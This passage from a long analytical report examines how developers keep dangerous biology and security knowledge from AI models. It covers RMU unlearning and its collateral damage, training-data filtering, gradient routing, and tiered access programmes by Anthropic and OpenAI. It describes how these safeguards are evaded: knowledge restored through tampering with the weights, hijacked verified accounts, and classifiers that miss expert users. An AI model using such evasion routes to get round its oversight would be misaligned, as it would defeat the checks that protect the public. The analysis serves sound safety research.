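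RMU protects knowledge only through its retain set. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts for this set but got better results with Wikipedia, because text too similar to the hazardous material could teach the model what it was supposed to forget. As a result, nothing in the training specifically protected ordinary virology.

### Damage to neighbouring fields

To find out what a model had kept, Li and colleagues used MMLU, the same collection of exam questions used in the seconds0 test of Fable 5, and a conversation test called MT-Bench. The table gives the results for Yi-34B, one of three open models they tried. Guessing would score about 25% on all of the multiple-choice questions.

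| Questions | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| **WMDP biology** | 75.3% | 30.7% |
| **WMDP computer security** | 49.7% | 29.0% |
| **All of MMLU** | 72.6% | 70.6% |
| **MMLU college biology** | 88.9% | 84.0% |
| **MMLU virology** | 57.2% | 22.3% |
| **MMLU college computer science** | 63.0% | 57.0% |
| **MMLU computer security** | 84.0% | 46.0% |

The overall MMLU score fell by only 2 points and the conversation score hardly changed, but the model did no better than guessing on virology and lost most of its advantage over guessing on computer security. Virology scores also fell in the other two models, from 52.4% to 25.9% in Zephyr-7B and from 50.0% to 34.3% in Mixtral-8x7B, while their overall scores fell by about 1 point each. Li and colleagues describe the lost material as introductory, so unlearning also removed knowledge that was not hazardous by their own definition.

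These losses barely show in the average MMLU score. Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, a web page about an earlier version of the method, describes accuracy on general knowledge as "nearly untouched". MMLU pools roughly 14,000 questions from 57 subjects (*ICCU*, 2026). If every subject counted equally, Yi-34B's loss of 34.9 points in virology would lower the average by 0.6 points, and its loss of 38 points in computer security by 0.7. The average is a fair guide for someone who asks about law, history and physics as often as virology, but not for virologists.

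Several later papers still measure side effects with the pooled MMLU score. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP computer security questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, while the model's MMLU score fell from 58.90% to 58.05%. In Li and colleagues' tests, the same model scored 65% on MMLU's computer security questions before unlearning. If it had dropped to guessing on those and lost nothing else, the average would have fallen by about 0.7 points, which is most of the change. The pooled score can't distinguish that outcome from a small loss spread across many subjects.

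A very low WMDP score can be a sign that unlearning has damaged the model. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters judged that 20 of 128 WMDP computer security questions didn't test dangerous knowledge at all. Suppose a model forgot everything dangerous and kept everything harmless. It would get about 27 of the other 108 questions right by guessing and would know the answers to many of the 20 harmless ones, for a score of up to 37%. A method that brings the score down to 25% has probably removed some harmless knowledge too. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) likewise concludes that low WMDP accuracy doesn't prove that forgetting was selective, and it still finds a clear trade-off between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping a model useful.

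Evaluations need to test the expertise closest to the removed material, such as vaccine design or clinical virology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) came closer to this by scoring high-school and college biology separately. But they excluded MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions because these overlapped too much with the material they were trying to remove. That was reasonable for testing whether other biology knowledge survived, but it means the test doesn't cover the needs of the people most likely to be affected.

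### Whether the knowledge is gone

Unlearning is supposed to give a stronger guarantee than refusal, since a model that lacks the knowledge can't provide it even when it complies with an attacker's request. This requires the knowledge to be absent, not just hard to reach. Li and colleagues thought RMU had done more than mask the knowledge, because simple tools for reading it out of the model's activations did hardly better than chance.

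*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposes a stricter definition of unlearning, under which the weights no longer depend on the removed fact. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that date instead, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way. In mathematical terms, the mutual information between the weights and the date should be zero.

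By this standard, the methods Deeb and Roger tested, including RMU, mostly hid knowledge instead of removing it, because the researchers could recover at least 88% of the accuracy that models had before unlearning. This figure slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, since a model without the knowledge would still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If the original accuracy was 60%, for example, 88% of it would be about 53%, or four-fifths of the original advantage over guessing. That is still far too much for a safeguard meant to remove the knowledge completely.

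O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer would get 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. A model that had merely forgotten the facts could still use that trick, yet Yi-34B scored only 30.7% after RMU. This suggests that RMU disrupts how the model handles a topic more than it erases particular facts. *K-Bench* (2026), which compares 13 unlearning methods, similarly warns about methods that intervene while the model is running and don't change its weights. They preserve general ability, but they may suppress an answer while leaving what produced it intact.

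Better methods might solve this problem, but other criticisms would apply even to perfect removal. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's output. A developer can delete a document from the training data and train a new model. But an idea such as "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" is a pattern that a model can learn from many texts, even if none of them states it outright.

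They give an example from image generation. The developers of the CommonCanvas model trained it only on openly licensed pictures, so its training data had no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. The model could still draw something very like him, because the data included photographs people had taken at places such as Disney World. Deleting more images would have made this less likely, but at some point it would also have removed other cartoon mice. Removal can easily be too narrow and too broad at once, and Bogen and colleagues see no obvious way to decide how much to remove.

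Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields, whereas a fact may be fairly localised. A model that has forgotten a method of attacking software may be able to work it out again from basic programming knowledge, which nobody would want to remove. They think unlearning suits privacy much better, because a person's records are specific data that a developer can identify.

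This argument is mostly theoretical, and its strength depends on the capability. Basic programming knowledge may be enough to rediscover a common kind of software flaw, but nobody can deduce the results of a difficult virology experiment from school biology. The argument becomes stronger as models get better at reasoning, because they can reconstruct missing knowledge from less of what remains.

Barez and colleagues also point out that removing knowledge can make a model less safe. A model without knowledge of security vulnerabilities may fail to recognise them, and could therefore introduce them into the code it writes. Safeguards need the knowledge too. Bogen and colleagues note that a filter must be able to recognise Spiderman to block pictures of him. Similarly, a classifier must be able to recognise dangerous virology to block it.

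### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

If knowledge is hard to remove from a trained model, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design but differed in how much biology-related text the researchers had filtered out of the training data.

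The researchers began with a list of specialist terms taken from 24,453 papers related to the WMDP biology questions, and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. The stronger filter removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of the smaller collection, with more scientific material, used in the last phase of training. The weaker filter did the same in the main phase. In the last phase, it passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which cleared about half of them, so the filter removed only 4.96% of that collection. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

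Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the hazardous topics. They scored close to chance when they evaluated each possible answer without the alternatives. They scored higher on ordinary multiple choice, perhaps because clues in the answers still helped. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology, including on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. However, the models were small, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one could answer half of the WMDP biology questions. A filter that removes more than 8% of documents might do more damage to a model that professionals would want to use.

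Filtering was also much harder to reverse than unlearning, withstanding over ten times as much deliberate tampering as the best post-training methods. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific knowledge because precise facts appear in relatively few documents. But filtering out abusive text doesn't reliably produce a model that avoids abuse, since a model can learn to be abusive without any particular facts.

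They also tried replacing the missing knowledge with falsehoods by training models on altered versions of the hazardous papers. This didn't work, and the models often scored higher on the hazardous questions afterwards, possibly because even false biology taught them enough vocabulary to guess well.

Filtering can't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models performed well when they could read the relevant summary before answering. This matters because many AI systems can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model, so the model may not add much. That is plausible for a single fact in a summary, but less convincing for a long technical paper that a novice couldn't follow without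 help.

Circuit breakers, which like RMU disrupt a model's internal processing of chosen topics, did make the models fail even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining them with filtering protected better than either method alone, though not against every kind of attack. But the combination would be worse for honest users. A vaccine researcher could give a filtered model the relevant papers and get help with them, but a model with circuit breakers might be unable to discuss them.

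When O'Brien and colleagues published their work in August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all mentioned filtering harmful material from training data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much of it, or how well the filtering worked. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how much the filters had reduced the models' usefulness to biologists.

Developers of specialised biology models have been more open. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. These exclusions are broad, and the vaccine researcher's question about antibodies concerns viral proteins. The same paper cites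 experiments on language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced the unwanted knowledge more in larger models. If this continues at larger sizes, filtering will keep knowledge from attackers more effectively, but it will also deprive honest specialists of more of the knowledge they need.

### Confining the knowledge to a detachable part

Some researchers hope to avoid this choice by teaching a model the hazardous knowledge but storing it in a part that can be switched off. In ordinary training, each piece of text produces a gradient, a set of small corrections that can affect all of the model's weights. A technique called gradient routing limits the corrections from chosen text to a chosen group of weights. If this works, a developer can route all the virology text to one group and later disable that group, which should remove most of the model's virology knowledge.

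Wybitul proposes combining gradient routing with unlearning. The developer would first make a model forget several restricted subjects, then use it to train a new model with a small "expert module" for each subject. A module would activate only when the model needed its subject, and this would alert a separate system to check whether the user had permission. An attacker who avoided the check by keeping the module inactive would also lose the knowledge inside it. This would be an advantage over classifiers, which an attacker can evade without making the main model less capable. Wybitul describes the design as entirely theoretical.

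The protein-model paper also discusses a training technique that can produce two models, one with the dual-use capability and one without. A company could then offer the first model to trusted users, which filtering alone doesn't allow.

Even if knowledge were detachable, the developer would still have to decide which part of the model each text should train. Immunology textbooks and virology papers both explain which viral features antibodies recognise. If only the papers train the virology module, the rest of the model will learn the same facts from the textbooks. If the textbooks train it too, switching off the module will also remove much of the model's knowledge of immunology. Barez and colleagues worry about skills that come from combining many subjects, and these would be even harder to confine to one module.

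### Why removal matters most for open-weight models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can use refusals, classifiers and account checks, and can change them after release. When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download it, run it without a classifier, train away its refusals and use it anonymously. The developer can't recall the copies if it later finds a problem. Keeping the knowledge out of the model is therefore one of the few protections that might last.

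RMU doesn't provide this protection. Li and colleagues found that people with access to the weights could restore the removed knowledge, and they recommended RMU mainly for models that stay on a company's servers. It can still help there, because a jailbroken model would have less to reveal. But companies that keep their models on their own servers also have other safeguards, so they need RMU less than developers who release their weights.

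Filtering is more promising for open models, and developers may be able to strengthen it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training steps that pushed the model away from the unwanted subject. Restoring the knowledge in a model with 1 billion parameters then took over 20 times as much text on that subject as it did after filtering alone. The method also weakened the model's other knowledge somewhat, but this trade-off improved as the models got larger.

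The study used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. A hospital adapting such a model to its own work would face the same obstacle as an attacker, because the method makes it hard for anyone to teach the model medicine. Researchers often choose open-weight models because they can adapt them, so tamper resistance removes part of the benefit of publishing the weights.

### Who loses the knowledge

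A clear advantage of removal over refusals is that it doesn't depend on judging each request, so users gain nothing by lying to the model. It can also be more precise than a crude classifier. Fable 5's original classifier blocked every high-school biology question in the seconds0 test, while Yi-34B still answered 84% of college biology questions correctly after RMU. The two methods differed much less on virology, where the classifier blocked most of the questions and RMU reduced Yi-34B's accuracy to chance level.

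The similarity on virology is to be expected if honest and malicious users need the same knowledge. Better engineering can prevent accidental damage, such as the loss of introductory virology, but it can't give a vaccine researcher knowledge that the developer removed on purpose.

For that researcher, removal may be worse than refusal. After a refusal, the researcher knows to look elsewhere, but a model without the knowledge may simply give a wrong answer. A company can also loosen a classifier within weeks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or switch it off for one customer, but restoring filtered knowledge would require retraining the model or keeping a second version for approved users.

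Removal therefore makes most sense for knowledge with very few honest users, or for open-weight models that could contribute to a catastrophe. In the second case, the developer may reasonably decide to withhold the knowledge even from specialists, since it can't check who they are once the weights are public. But it has to decide before release, and the decision applies to every virologist who might use the model.

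## Tiered access: different capabilities for different users

Unlike filtering or unlearning, tiered access could let a company answer the vaccine researcher's question about viral surface proteins but refuse the same question from a stranger.

### Wybitul's design

Wybitul proposes that a company refuse grey-zone requests by default and let users unlock particular subjects by proving something about themselves. To set this up, the company and outside experts would sort sensitive knowledge into content categories by field and level of risk. Existing rules mostly classify whole organisms or chemicals, so the experts would have to divide these further. For a dangerous pathogen, they might rate knowledge about obtaining it separately from knowledge about laboratory equipment, depending on how often each serves harmless and harmful ends. They would then choose a credential for each category,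 as in Wybitul's example from biology:

| Risk | Example of content | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Basic knowledge | None |
| **Moderate** | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique | ID check |
| **High** | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certification |

An ID check costs less than $2 per user. Wybitul expects it mainly to deter misuse and leave a record for investigators. A government certificate for handling dangerous pathogens is better evidence that a user can be trusted, because an authority has already assessed whether they can do that work responsibly.

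While the model writes an answer, a classifier or similar system would check whether the answer belongs to a restricted category and, if so, whether the user has the right credential. If the answer is clearly restricted and the user lacks the credential, the system can refuse and tell the user which one is needed. In a borderline case, it might let the model finish, keep a fuller log and send the answer for review before the user sees it. Users who repeatedly break the rules could face tighter limits.

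Refusing by default also makes it harder to get help with a harmful task by splitting it into innocent-looking questions. A model with ordinary safeguards may answer all of them, but under tiered access an attacker would need a credential for every restricted piece. This doesn't help if the pieces are too basic to restrict. Wybitul also concedes that some harmful knowledge may break down only into parts that honest researchers need.

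### Who pays for verification

The burden of verification depends on what it replaces. If a company offers it only for requests it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users lose nothing. They can verify and get an answer, or ignore the offer and get the same refusal as before. A few attackers may get through, but Wybitul thinks companies can make the checks strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority.

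If a company instead starts requiring verification for questions it now answers freely, every legitimate user has to go through the process, and those who can't complete it lose access. But the company also stops some attackers who currently get answers.

It's hard to tell which of these a company is doing, because a company with a verification scheme may feel freer to refuse the public, and nobody can observe what it would have refused if it had never planned one. For example, when Anthropic loosened Fable 5's block in August 2026, it left professional biology research to trusted access. Without that option, it might have felt more pressure to narrow the block further.

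Wybitul argues that tiered access is worth its drawbacks for pathogen queries. Even a badly designed system that demanded verification for every pathogen query would affect only 0.85% of queries. This estimate comes from a dataset of 1 million anonymised conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans, grouped by topic. Wybitul added up the shares of topics whose descriptions contained fragments such as "virus", "genom" or "neuro". A similar search for any kind of biology gave 2.98%.

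The 0.85% figure is rough. It is inflated because fragments like "neuro" include a lot that is unrelated to pathogens. But the data also leave out businesses that build Claude into their own software, which may well include drug companies. Wybitul compares the figure with the roughly 0.5% of queries that one of Anthropic's earlier classifiers wrongly refused. This comparison is a little unfair to verification, because a user who can pass a check has to do so only once but could be refused every day.

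### The million requests again

In the hypothetical service, 100 of 1,000,000 requests are malicious. If malicious and legitimate users ask the same things, a content-based rule that blocks 95 of the malicious requests also blocks 95% of the legitimate ones, so only 49,995 of the 999,900 legitimate requests get an answer.

Suppose the company verifies users instead. Each user sends one request, and 90% of legitimate users and 5% of malicious users pass. The company then serves 899,910 legitimate requests and 5 malicious ones. It stops as many malicious users as the content-based rule did but serves 18 times as many legitimate users.

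Tiered access doesn't violate the statistical limit on refusals, which applies to rules that can't depend on the sender. Once a company knows whether a user has passed a check, it can base its decision on both the text and the credential. The relevant distance is then between the two groups' combinations of text and credential, which is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 in this example, although the distance between the texts alone is 0. Extra information about users can't reduce this distance, but increases it only if malicious users fail the check more often than honest ones.

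The result depends heavily on the invented 5% pass rate for malicious users. If half of them passed, the company would serve 50 malicious requests and the distance would fall to 0.40. Verification would still turn away 99,990 legitimate requests. The example doesn't show whether real credentials reveal enough about a user's purpose to achieve anything like 5%.

### The case for favouring defenders

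Tiered access can also give defenders an advantage. In computer security, this strategy is called differential access. Its supporters argue that companies too often judge a capability by the harm it could do and overlook the harm of withholding it. An attacker who can't use one company's model may turn to an open-weight model that is nearly as good, steal a better one or, in the case of a state, build its own. Defenders who follow the rules would then face AI-assisted attacks without comparable help.

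Under differential access, a developer would promote low-risk tools to everybody, offer riskier ones to vetted defenders under supervision, and limit the most dangerous to a few organisations. Choosing the defenders is difficult because those best able to keep a powerful model secure are often already large and well funded. Schools and hospitals also suffer ransomware attacks, but may not have the staff to use such a model. A developer can partly address this by favouring people whose work protects others, such as software suppliers, since a single fix can protect everyone who installs it.

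Giving biologists a head start helps less than giving one to security teams. Once a security team has fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, attackers can't use that flaw against them, but nobody can immunize people against a virus that doesn't exist yet.

### Anthropic's security tiers

Anthropic's programme for security professionals is one of the most detailed working examples. People don't need it for everyday tasks such as reviewing code or fixing known problems. It is for work that the public models tend to block, including penetration testing, in which a team simulates an attack with the owner's permission. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

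| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may apply** | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| **What it allows** | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
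| **Approved users** | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| **Evidence** | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also proof of security work, such as an accreditation or certified testers | Also authority to test such systems, and an account of what Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| **Data retention** | Required, with some exemptions | Required, with some exemptions | Required, with some exemptions |
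| **Target review time** | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |
| **Banned in every tier** | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, requests with stated malicious intent | Same | Same |

Anthropic can refuse most of the banned activities to everyone without blocking many legitimate uses. For the rest, it relies on vetting users.

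The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 security tasks at three levels of access. Without verification, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards.

These results made Anthropic confident that it could safely give more defenders advanced capabilities. They show that the tiers give different users different capabilities, but they can't show that the people in each tier are honest. An attacker who got into the Red Team tier would have met no resistance on any of these tasks.

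Anthropic can also limit what users do by giving them a model's output without direct access to the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer a model directly. Anthropic's Claude Security product runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches, but the customer can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. This requires less trust in each customer than direct access does, but it still requires some, because a list of unpatched flaws would be useful to an attacker who submitted somebody else's code.

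### Project Glasswing and the June admission

Before the three tiers existed, Anthropic chose more directly which defenders got access. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, giving about 50 organisations an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search important software for vulnerabilities. The organisations included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to CyberScoop.

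In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. It chose organisations whose code could be catastrophic if successfully attacked, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also explained why the public couldn't yet use a model with these abilities. A general release would require highly robust safeguards against misuse. Anthropic hadn't yet developed them and, to its knowledge, neither had any other AI developer. Anthropic wrote that making safeguards both strong and precise enough was a major challenge because computer security has helpful and destructive uses.

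A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. The release is consistent with the admission, because Fable 5 blocked dual-use security work for honest users as well as attackers, and Anthropic relied on Glasswing to serve some of those honest users. The admission therefore supports the critics of refusals on what developers could do in June 2026. It doesn't support the claim that better safeguards are impossible, and by September Anthropic was willing to let the public search for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1.

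Anthropic also expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. If so, restricting Mythos could only give defenders limited time to find and fix flaws first.

### What the vulnerability counts show

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the vulnerabilities had been rated critical or high severity. The partners' total comes from a survey of only some of them, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

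Few of the findings in Anthropic's public ledger had been marked as fixed by 2 November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The ledger, which is a separate count from the partners' survey, reported 37,966 findings. Anthropic had published 7,349 of them and marked 217 as fixed. VulnCheck, which sells security services, called this a staggering failure.

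The 217 fixes are about 0.6% of the 37,966 findings, but this rate is probably too low to be a fair measure, because Anthropic had apparently not yet reported most of the findings to the software's maintainers. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that 5,276 published entries remained after removing duplicates and withdrawn entries, and that Anthropic had reported all but 193 of those to maintainers. The 217 fixes are about 4% of the reported entries, which is still low. The ledger may also miss some fixes, since VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic.

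Some of the reports were also wrong. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 examined so far, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine still needed assessment. Anthropic claims in its ledger that 94.2% of findings are genuine. One project's results can't disprove that average, but maintainers like Stenberg have to spend time on each false report.

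Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck. That may be because defenders fixed the others in time, or because most were never much use to attackers.

These figures don't measure whether restricting access made anyone safer. That would require comparing what the partners found with what they would have found using public models, and estimating what attackers would have done with Mythos. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that its partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. It had said in June that the bottleneck was verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, so a better tool for finding them may not reduce risk much by itself.

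### OpenAI's security programme

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026 and by April was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), approved users get existing models with fewer interruptions. Users willing to undergo further verification can request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI trained to refuse legitimate security work less often. It can also analyse compiled programs without their source code. Even trusted users may not use OpenAI's models to steal data, create malware or test systems without authorisation.

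Wybitul thought it impractical to train a separate model for each level of access, because a company might need dozens of models. GPT-5.4-Cyber is a version of this approach. One model for computer security is manageable, but Wybitul's objection would apply if OpenAI wanted a different model for each branch of biology.

OpenAI says it doesn't want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It prefers objective criteria and automated checks, so that it can admit many people without judging each one. This approach is easier to use for a low-risk tier than a high-risk one. OpenAI first released GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

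### Access for biologists

Biologists have fewer options. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program reduces the biology safeguards for vetted researchers, but IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* describes it as invite-only, so a legitimate virologist may be unable to join.

OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, its specialised model for life sciences research, to companies after a governance review and to government and public-health teams on request. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes an extension that sponsors access for developers working on defences against pandemics and biological attacks. One of these developers, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, wants to improve the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI is also giving access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works to develop vaccines faster.

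OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* considers an applicant's biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. Its models give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still block content associated with weaponisation.

Tiered access may be most useful in biodefence, where researchers need much of the same knowledge as weapon-makers. But a vetting mistake could also do the most damage there. OpenAI's biodefence announcement describes partners and plans but no results, so it can't be used to compare the benefits with that risk.

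### Exclusion, surveillance and stolen accounts

Tiered access is most likely to disadvantage researchers without a large institution behind them. An independent security researcher can apply for Defense Access but not Red Team Access, however skilled they are. To qualify, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation, membership or published finding needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and recent evidence of its work. Biologists face a similar problem if a company requires a certificate that their country doesn't issue.

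Wybitul suggests that companies work with regional authorities and approve such people manually in the meantime. The existing programmes also have some routes for outsiders. Individuals can get Defense Access with a photo ID and a description of their work, and qualified people around the world can apply for OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software. But money doesn't solve the problem for a legitimate researcher who can't produce the right evidence.

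People outside the programmes also have to put up with the public safeguards. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code to find interesting patterns in a common programming tool's settings and getting an error message about restricted content.

Verification also links a person's identity to their questions. According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), security specialists in Anthropic's programme accept closer monitoring in return for looser filters. Their questions could reveal an unpatched flaw or an unpublished discovery, so a leak could be very damaging.

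Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and tools that analyse usage without exposing individual conversations. Anthropic exempts some organisations from data retention and plans to let eligible ones store the data on cloud systems they control. However, less monitoring makes it harder to catch an approved user who turns to crime, so OpenAI warns that it may limit its more permissive models where it can't see how people use them.

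Attackers who can't pass verification may try to take over the account of someone who has. Anthropic limits this risk by capping the number of Red Team users and requiring their employers to use phishing-resistant logins, control the users' devices and carry out background checks. Defense users can connect their own software to Claude with digital keys that expire within seven days, but Anthropic will stop allowing these keys on 15 December 2026. These rules make theft harder, but a thief who succeeds still gets all the access that Anthropic gave the account's owner.

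### Companies as gatekeepers

Someone also has to decide which applicants count as defenders. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage in computer security, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. A security firm that gets a better model months before its rivals may win their customers, even if its staff are no more skilled. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

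The companies can reply that they publish their criteria, and that a rejected applicant to Anthropic's programme can try again after seven days. Published criteria make favouritism easier to spot, but they still reflect choices about whose work matters. Anthropic's decision to prioritise code that protects over 100 million people was a reasonable way to reduce the largest risks, but it put a small country's hospital system further back in the queue.

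Refusing everyone would avoid favouritism, but then no applicant could use the model. An imperfect application process is still an improvement for a researcher who would otherwise get only refusals. The complaint about favouritism is stronger when a company restricts something that used to be open, or when a rival benefits from access that the researcher can't get.

### Why tiers still need a classifier

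Tiered access still depends on detecting restricted content, but this is easier than with refusals alone, because the classifier only has to identify the subject, not the user's intentions.

Detection also determines how many people have to verify. Suppose 8,500 of the hypothetical service's 1,000,000 requests concern pathogens, in line with Wybitul's 0.85%, and all 100 malicious requests are among them. If the classifier flags exactly these 8,500 and the same proportions of users pass verification, the company turns away 840 legitimate requests instead of 99,990 and still serves only 5 malicious ones.

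If the classifier misses 20 of the malicious requests, however, their senders never have to verify their identity. Another four get through by passing the check, for a total of 24. Stricter ID checks could stop those four but not the other 20.

The classifier can wrongly block approved users too. Anthropic warns members of its security programme that they may still see refusals and blocks on permitted work. Its biology safeguards also apply in full to every member, because approval in one subject doesn't extend to another.

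## Customer verification: what identity shows about purpose

Even if a classifier flags exactly the right requests, tiered access depends on what the company can learn about the person asking. In the hypothetical service, the figure of only 5% of malicious users passing the check was an assumption. Nobody has measured the real figure, which depends on what the company checks and who the malicious users are.

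### Four things a check can establish

Customer verification can try to establish who someone is, where they work, what they are competent or authorised to do, and what they intend. A passport can confirm a name, and an employer can confirm a job. A biosafety certificate shows that an authority has judged someone fit to do certain work. No document confirms what someone intends, and applicants write their own statements of purpose.

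Names, jobs and certificates are still evidence about intentions, because many people who mean harm will lack them. Suppose one user in 10,000 is malicious, and 90% of honest users and 5% of malicious ones can produce a certificate. Among users who produce one, about one in 180,000 is malicious.

Staff at a state weapons laboratory may have passports, employers and certificates as good as anyone's. If malicious users could produce the certificate as often as honest ones, one in 10,000 approved users would be malicious, the same proportion as before the check.

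Evidence that someone is competent is also evidence that they could use a dangerous answer. With the service's original figures, malicious users are 18 times rarer among certificate holders than among users in general. But if a malicious certificate holder could do 20 times as much harm with the answer, answering only certificate holders would carry slightly more expected harm per request than answering everyone. The factor of 20 is invented, and an expert might need the answer less than a novice. Still, a company that checks only competence could select the people who would be most dangerous if they meant harm.

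### Five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives some idea of how these kinds of evidence work in practice. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development.

| Research | Possible benefit | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity | Vaccines and treatments | A military research institute was to carry out the work |
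| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Spotting dangerous natural strains early | The work could create a virus with pandemic potential |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable immune defences | Weakening such a virus | The same knowledge could help preserve or strengthen it |
| A collection of venom molecules and a system for improving them | Painkillers and antidepressants | Some of the molecules could paralyse people |
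| Redesigning toxins on a computer | Mostly medical, as the researcher described it | The researcher told Claude to keep descriptions vague in progress reports |

Anthropic banned the accounts even though it described the people involved as working scientists and did not assert that they intended harm. In the venom and toxin cases, it said the users had broken its rules on which countries may use Claude. Those bans therefore relied on where the users were, which Anthropic could establish without being able to determine what the research was for.

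The classifiers had mixed results. They blocked the chikungunya requests and kept the bird flu researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic thinks gave limited and mostly clerical help. But Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole orthopoxvirus grant application in about an hour, and the venom and toxin work went ahead with little hindrance. Anthropic had designed that classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new molecules.

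Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't prevent the harm while allowing the benefits in highly technical fields, because it can't reliably identify a user's intent. This is very close to Wybitul's argument, and it comes from a company that would gain from serving everyone. Anthropic also concluded that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. These cases give less support to that conclusion, because Anthropic's own investigators could see much more than a classifier and still couldn't determine the purpose of the research.

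Sometimes even the researcher doesn't know the purpose of the work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because their superiors hadn't told them the overall goal. Such a scientist could describe the project honestly and still be helping to make a weapon.

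Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and Anthropic didn't say how many of the rest had notable dual-use potential. The search suggests that affiliation with a suspicious institution is a reason to look more closely but poor evidence of a particular project's purpose.

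### What verification would have changed

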